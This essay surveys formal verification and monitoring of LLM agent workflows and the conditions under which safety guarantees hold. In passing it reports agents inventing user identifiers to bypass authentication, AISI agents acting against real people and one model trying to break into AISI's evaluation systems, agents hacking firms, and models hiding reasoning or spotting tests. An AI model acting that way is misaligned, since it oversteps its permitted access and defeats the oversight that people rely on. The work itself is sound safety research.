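Many developers build agents with frameworks that represent the workflow as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The tool labels each step, for instance as a model call, a tool or a human review. It then runs six structural checks, such as looking for steps with no way out, and searches the product of the graph and a policy automaton. The search follows every edge, so it covers every choice the model could make, along with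 some paths that no real run would take.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, which had 5 to 12 steps and included typical mistakes. The tool found structural defects in five workflows and reported that ten had no human step, although some of those ten were low-risk and may not have needed one. It also found that one workflow lacked a review after an email draft, which ten random runs of that workflow had not revealed.

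The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The policy searches covered at most 24 product states, but they should also scale well, since combining a 5,000-node graph with a three-state automaton gives at most 15,000 product states.

The tool would not fully cover the refund example. Its policy language cannot directly require an approval before a payment. The sample policy for software deployment requires an approval after the deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and requests approval afterwards would pass. A separate check can establish that every path to a chosen tool goes through a human step. This would catch the shortcut for small refunds but not the retry.

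In LangGraph, the tool also recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names. It therefore misses reviews with other names and raises false alarms. More seriously, an automatic step called "human resources lookup" would presumably count as a review, so the check could pass when it shouldn't.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, began by collecting 861 developer reports of mistakes from 13 frameworks. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning errors in how the steps are connected or coordinated. About a quarter are visible in the graph alone. In one incident, two agents passed work back and forth in a loop with no exit and ran up a $47,000 bill. The rest depend on how individual steps behave. For example, two steps running in parallel may write to the same variable, so one result overwrites the other.

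Their tool, APSIS, translates workflows from six frameworks into a common graph with labels for such behaviour, and searches it for 12 bug patterns. Where the workflow can branch, APSIS allows any of the possible next steps. Chen and colleagues tested it on 135 buggy workflows and their corrected versions:

| Method | Buggy workflows flagged | Corrected workflows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |
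| CodeQL, a general code analyser, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models as judges | 77% to 88% | 49% to 67% |

Ninety-one percent of the workflows APSIS flagged were buggy. It found half of the bugs when it used only the patterns that depend on the graph's structure. A typical analysis took 0.7 seconds. APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in public projects. The maintainers have fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three.

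APSIS missed about 22 of the 135 bugs, so a workflow that passes may still be faulty. Agentproof's search can prove that a policy holds on every path, if the extracted graph and the policy are correct. Chen and colleagues don't compare the two tools.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. It lists Agentproof among 15 that check an agent's plan or workflow before it runs. Most of these need a finite workflow fixed in advance, but many agents decide their next steps as they go.

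Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence that static checks find structural defects in under a second as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, because it comes from one study of 18 workflows. The grade is about how well the tool performs in practice, not whether its proofs are valid. APSIS, which came later, also analyses workflows before they run. It makes a stronger case that such analysis is useful because it uses real bug reports and the maintainers' fixes, but it too is a single study.

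### Harm through permitted actions

The refund proof doesn't show that a refund is deserved or that the reply is true. The model could still promise the customer money that will never arrive, or include another customer's address in the reply. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee, because these depend on what the text means, not on which action the model takes.

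The graph can also omit important details of an action. Suppose the reviewer approves a payment of £20, and the model then calls the payment tool with £2,000 and a different account number. In the graph, this is still a payment after an approval, so the policy holds. To prevent this, the program should take the amount and account from the approved request, and the policy should require the payment to match that request.

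Agents do exploit such gaps. In one study of customer-service tasks covered by the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user identifiers to get past authentication. A worst-case proof doesn't guarantee that tasks get completed either, because an agent that never pays anyone still satisfies the refund policy.

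To prove more about the quality of the work, we have to assume something about the model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each model step a precondition and a postcondition, and assumes that a step whose precondition holds can produce a result that meets its postcondition. The proof shows that the steps fit together, but it does not cover a model that may do anything.

### General tools

If the "assess" step includes a command-line shell and the payment credentials are on the same machine, the model can write a command that pays the customer directly. An accurate graph would need an edge for this, and the bound on unapproved payments would be 1. A browser logged in to the payment service has the same effect. Moon and Varshney point out that with a general shell, the guarantee is only as strong as whatever restricts the shell.

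A sandbox can limit which files and websites the agent can reach, but many policies are more specific. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles a bibliography and may use only entries from a trusted database. If the agent can run arbitrary code, it can invent an entry and write it to the file. Giving the agent only a tool that fetches an entry and saves it would prevent this, but the agent then could not use code to sort or filter the entries first.

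Zhou and colleagues instead let the model write programs in Haskell, a language whose types record what effects a program can have. Database entries have a special type that the agent's code can't create, and the function that writes to the file accepts only that type. Before a program runs, the type checker rejects it if it breaks this rule. The guarantee again holds for every model, because it covers every program that passes the check. It requires that types and the library's own checks can enforce the policy, and that all of the agent's code goes through the type checker.

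### Adding narrower intervals

If we know more about one decision, we can replace its interval [0, 1] with a narrower one and leave the other intervals unchanged. The result is an interval MDP, and Volk and colleagues show that Storm can analyse such models.

Suppose we could show that, at each decision, the model asks for a review of a fraudulent request with probability at most 0.05. This wouldn't improve the 3% bound in the refund example. In the worst case, the model otherwise looks up the order, returns to "assess" and decides again, so it eventually asks for all three reviews. But if the program also limits the model to ten decisions per request, the probability of a wrong payment is at most $10\times0.05\times0.01$, or 0.5%.

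The 0.05 is hard to justify because it has to hold at every visit to "assess", whatever the customer has written and whatever has happened so far. BEAVER can bound the model's answer to one exact prompt, but customers can write endless different requests. Testing gives a weaker result. If the model didn't ask for a review in any of 59 independent fraudulent requests, we could be 95% confident that, on average, it asks for one in fewer than 5% of requests like those. But a fraudster can search for wording that works much more often. The test also covers only the first decision, not what the model does after a rejection.

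The company could make the decision easier to analyse by replacing the customer's text with a form. With five ranges of amounts, four reasons and three types of customer, there are only 60 possible prompts, provided the program also keeps the history of the run out of the prompt. The company could then try to bound each one with BEAVER. Worst-case intervals are easiest to obtain when there are so few prompts, but the company could then also store an answer to each in a table and do without the language model.

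Moon and Varshney leave to future work a formal way of combining their guarantee with statistical results about a model's output. Any combined guarantee would also depend on which language model is used. If the company switches to a new one, it has to establish the 0.05 again, while the proof that every payment needs an approval still holds.

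## What must hold for a guarantee to mean something in deployment?

The proof that every payment needs an approval holds for any language model, but it assumes that the graph matches the running program and that unapproved payments are the harm to prevent. A model checker can't test these assumptions, because it works only on the finite model. Its result applies to the deployed agent only if the unsafe label captures the harm that matters, the environment model includes everything the agent can affect, the abstract state keeps all relevant history, and the language model, tools and inputs stay the same as those analysed.

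### How a doubtful condition limits the claim

Let $b$ be the proven bound on the failure probability when all four conditions hold, and let $q$ be the probability that at least one of them doesn't. The proof gives no information about that case, so we have to assume that the agent then fails:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le(1-q)\,b+q.$$

With $b=0.0001$ and $q=0.01$, the overall bound is 0.0101. Using smaller cells to reduce $b$ to zero would only lower the bound to 0.01, while reducing $q$ to 0.001 would lower it to 0.0011. If each of the four conditions has a 1% chance of failing, $q$ may be as high as 0.04.

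A broken condition doesn't always lead to harm, so the true risk may be much lower. But to use a lower number, we would need evidence about what happens outside the model. The value of $q$ usually comes from judgement or past experience, so the overall figure is an estimate even if $b$ is a worst-case bound.

It also matters what the 1% refers to. If one run in 100 receives an input that the model doesn't cover, the proof doesn't cover about 10,000 of a million runs. If the 1% is instead the chance that a developer left a transition out of the model, the proof covers either all million runs or none.

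*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calculates how a guarantee weakens over long runs. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model also satisfies it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is 37%. The formula requires $\varepsilon$ to bound the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If $\varepsilon$ bounds only the overall chance at each step, errors at different steps could all fall in different runs, and the guaranteed probability is only $1-n\varepsilon$, which is zero in this example.

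Agents now take on tasks of this length. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model with a 27-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Such a task could easily involve 1,000 tool calls, but Bacci and Parker's bounds for probabilistic policies cover only 6 to 20 steps.

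A 50% success rate is also far from a guarantee. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no figure for 99% reliability because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### When the label misses the harm

In the car model, a state is unsafe if the gap to the car ahead is under 10 metres. A controller that brakes hard whenever it can will keep that gap, but the car behind may run into it. This definition of unsafe doesn't cover that crash, so the failure probability stays at zero.

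Training can make this problem worse. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law because a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. *Trainify*, for example, retrains a controller until it satisfies the stated property, so the controller may learn to exploit whatever the property leaves out.

Errors can also enter when someone translates a policy from ordinary language into a formal one. Dantas and colleagues' survey of agent safety reports a benchmark on which language models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Such translations are usually valid PDDL, so a syntax check won't catch the mistakes, and the verifier's proof, though correct, will be about a different policy from the one intended.

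One remedy is to define safety for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we can formalise what it means for a car to avoid a collision even if we can't formalise what it means for its camera software to recognise objects correctly. Another is to make the label deliberately too broad, which also blocks some harmless actions.

They also suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. For finite automata, an ordinary search can do this. Suppose we aren't sure whether the refund policy should be "every payment needs its own approval" or "no payment before the first approval". The shortest run that only the second policy allows is approve, pay, pay. A person can then decide whether the second payment is acceptable. But the search can't find a harm that neither policy covers.

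This work becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann expects trust in a guarantee to depend mainly on its specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people write and audit them.

### When the agent can reach outside the model

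In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. The agents had internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several similar incidents across the sector. In another test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, AISI found that a model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other firms.

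A finite model of such a test might have states for scanning the target, breaking in and finishing, but none for a stranger's server. We could then prove that, in the model, the agent never attacks anyone else, but the proof would be irrelevant to the real test.

Dalrymple and colleagues make coverage part of their definition of a guarantee. The model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible more than can really happen. They suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set, which avoids predicting what anyone will do. The refund workflow treats customers this way, since it allows them to write anything.

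If an agent has open internet access, a model that covers everything that could happen would only bound the probability of failure at 1, which guarantees nothing. It is more practical to restrict the agent until a small model is accurate. Before resuming most of its tests, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. A proof that assumes such controls depends on them working.

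Monitoring can also show that a model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a self-driving car should check its assumptions as it drives and switch to a backup controller when they fail. This check is simple with a finite model. After every step, a program looks up whether the model allows the observed transition, and a single transition that it doesn't allow refutes the model.

Wrong probabilities take longer to detect. If the brakes fail 2% of the time and the model assumes at most 1%, the monitor needs roughly a thousand uses of the brakes to detect the difference reliably. The monitor can check only what it records, so it may miss an attack on an outside server if the attack doesn't change any of the variables in the model. By the time it raises an alarm, the first unmodelled step has already happened.

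### When the state forgets something

Suppose the refund program allows payments under £20 without approval. The model could then pay a customer £2,000 in about a hundred payments. If the abstract state records only the current payment, each payment looks acceptable. Adding the customer's running total to the state, in whole pounds up to £100, makes the abstract model about a hundred times larger but lets the search find the violation.

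How much history the state needs depends on the kind of guarantee. A workflow proof that allows the language model any choice can leave out history that affects only those choices. It must keep whatever determines which actions the program offers, what those actions do and whether the result is unsafe. In the refund example, the reviewer's error rate of 0.01 has to hold on every review. If reviewers are more likely to approve a request the third time they see it, the state must include the number of earlier reviews, and each number needs its own error rate.

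A chain fitted to traces needs more, because any history that changes what the agent does next can create a hidden mode. The agent's written reasoning is an obvious place to look for such modes. A note saying "skip the tests", for instance, could distinguish two runs that otherwise look the same.

That source of information is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

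The full text is still a complete concrete state, but someone who groups texts by their written plans will have fewer clues about which texts to separate.

The surest way to satisfy this condition is to limit what the agent can remember, as in the refund form, where the run's history was kept out of the prompt. But an agent that works for hours may need more memory than that to do its job.

### When the deployed system changes

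Bounds on a language model's behaviour no longer apply if the supplier updates the model, which can happen without a change of name, or if a developer edits the prompt. The environment can also change in response to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once people are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. A million miles of safe driving would then be weaker evidence about the next million, even if the software stayed the same.

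Customers also need to know that the system they are using is the one the proof describes, but they can't see inside it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) sees no way to check this for a chatbot on the internet, and concludes that guarantees would require continuous inspection of hardware, source code and design documents, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

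Ammann lists the same question among the programme's open problems and mentions cryptographic proofs and confidential computing as possible starting points. For example, the analysis could record a hash, a short fingerprint, of the weights, prompts and tool code. Secure hardware could then certify that the running system has the same hash without revealing the weights. If the hardware is trustworthy, this would detect a changed model or tool, but not a change in the inputs or in how people behave.

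### The case for model-based guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. A sound finite abstraction provides a sound upper bound on the failure probability, which is level 9. Level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check. Their definition also admits estimates that would converge to a correct bound with enough computation, but until they converge, they are still estimates in the sense used here.

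Their main argument is that testing isn't enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. A system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find. Powerful AI will also change the situations in which people use it, so past tests will become less relevant.

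They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for modelling but weaker evidence for proof, because structural engineering models, as Dickson says, estimate how likely a structure is to fail rather than guarantee that it won't.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI system could reliably carry out a dangerous plan only in a predictable world, so an adequate model should be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a model at least makes them explicit.

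The second reply is the weakest, because a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can find it without understanding the whole system. The third reply is right, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

### Where the critics are right

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the physical world precisely enough for a proof to cover them. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers formally checked its onboard software for design errors, but they had no proof about the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software faults account for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

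For biological threats, Dickson compares what a proof might need with what researchers can simulate. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus's effects can take years to appear. Measuring the starting conditions would be just as hard. A map of one millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also considers the biological modelling far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

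A commenter replying to Dickson's essay calls the biological example a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much narrower, DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine won't make them, not a simulated body.

The reply is persuasive for this narrower proposal, but Dickson also quotes the same paper's broader aim of keeping the risk of harmful uses below a set bound. The narrow version still depends on the four conditions. The list won't include pathogens nobody has identified, and a customer might order a forbidden sequence in pieces from several suppliers.

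Dickson also predicted that AI would greatly help with these guarantees only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Dickson accepted that AI could help find proofs, but had doubts about modelling and specification. So the rapid progress since then in AI-written proofs doesn't settle the disagreement.

### What Safeguarded AI is now trying to do

Safeguarded AI is the largest test of the approach described here. ARIA, a British government research agency, backs it with £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* described nine teams working on quantitative guarantees in safety-critical applications.

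The programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for specialised AI went to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. It made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme ends in 2027.

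ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to its critics. But the changes move the programme to an area where Dickson's objections are weaker, because software follows exact rules that a model can include in full. There is also a precedent in an earlier American programme that Ammann cites, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Physical systems such as energy grids remain a longer-term aim.

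### Objections to finite models in particular

Dickson's five objections apply to any proof about a physical system, not just to proofs that use a finite model. A finite abstraction partly answers the objection about measurement, because its bound holds for every state in a cell. If a sensor shows only that the gap is between 10 and 12 metres, the bound for the cell covering that range still applies.

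The cells do cause other problems. They add slack, and an accurate physical model can need so many of them that dividing it up is impossible. Ammann wants the programme's toolkit to handle systems whose state spaces aren't finite or discrete.

One alternative is a certificate, a function that proves a property without dividing the states into cells. Suppose a function $V$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$ is at most $V(s)$. If it were higher, the average of $V$ over runs stopped at their first unsafe state would eventually exceed $V(s)$, where it started.

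For example, suppose the gap to the car ahead grows by 4 metres with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise shrinks by 4, and a crash means a gap of zero or less. The function $V=9^{-\text{gap}/4}$ meets all three requirements, since its average after one step is $0.9/9+0.1\times9=1$ times its current value. The probability of ever crashing from a 12-metre gap is therefore at most 1/729, or about 0.0014. The same formula gives a bound for every starting gap, with no limit on the number of steps.

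Ammann expects AI to find such functions for systems where people can't write them by hand. For a neural controller, someone still has to prove that $V$ meets the requirements in every state, which means bounding the network's behaviour again. A certificate also depends on the same four conditions. If an agent can act on a server that the model leaves out, a proof without cells won't cover those actions either.
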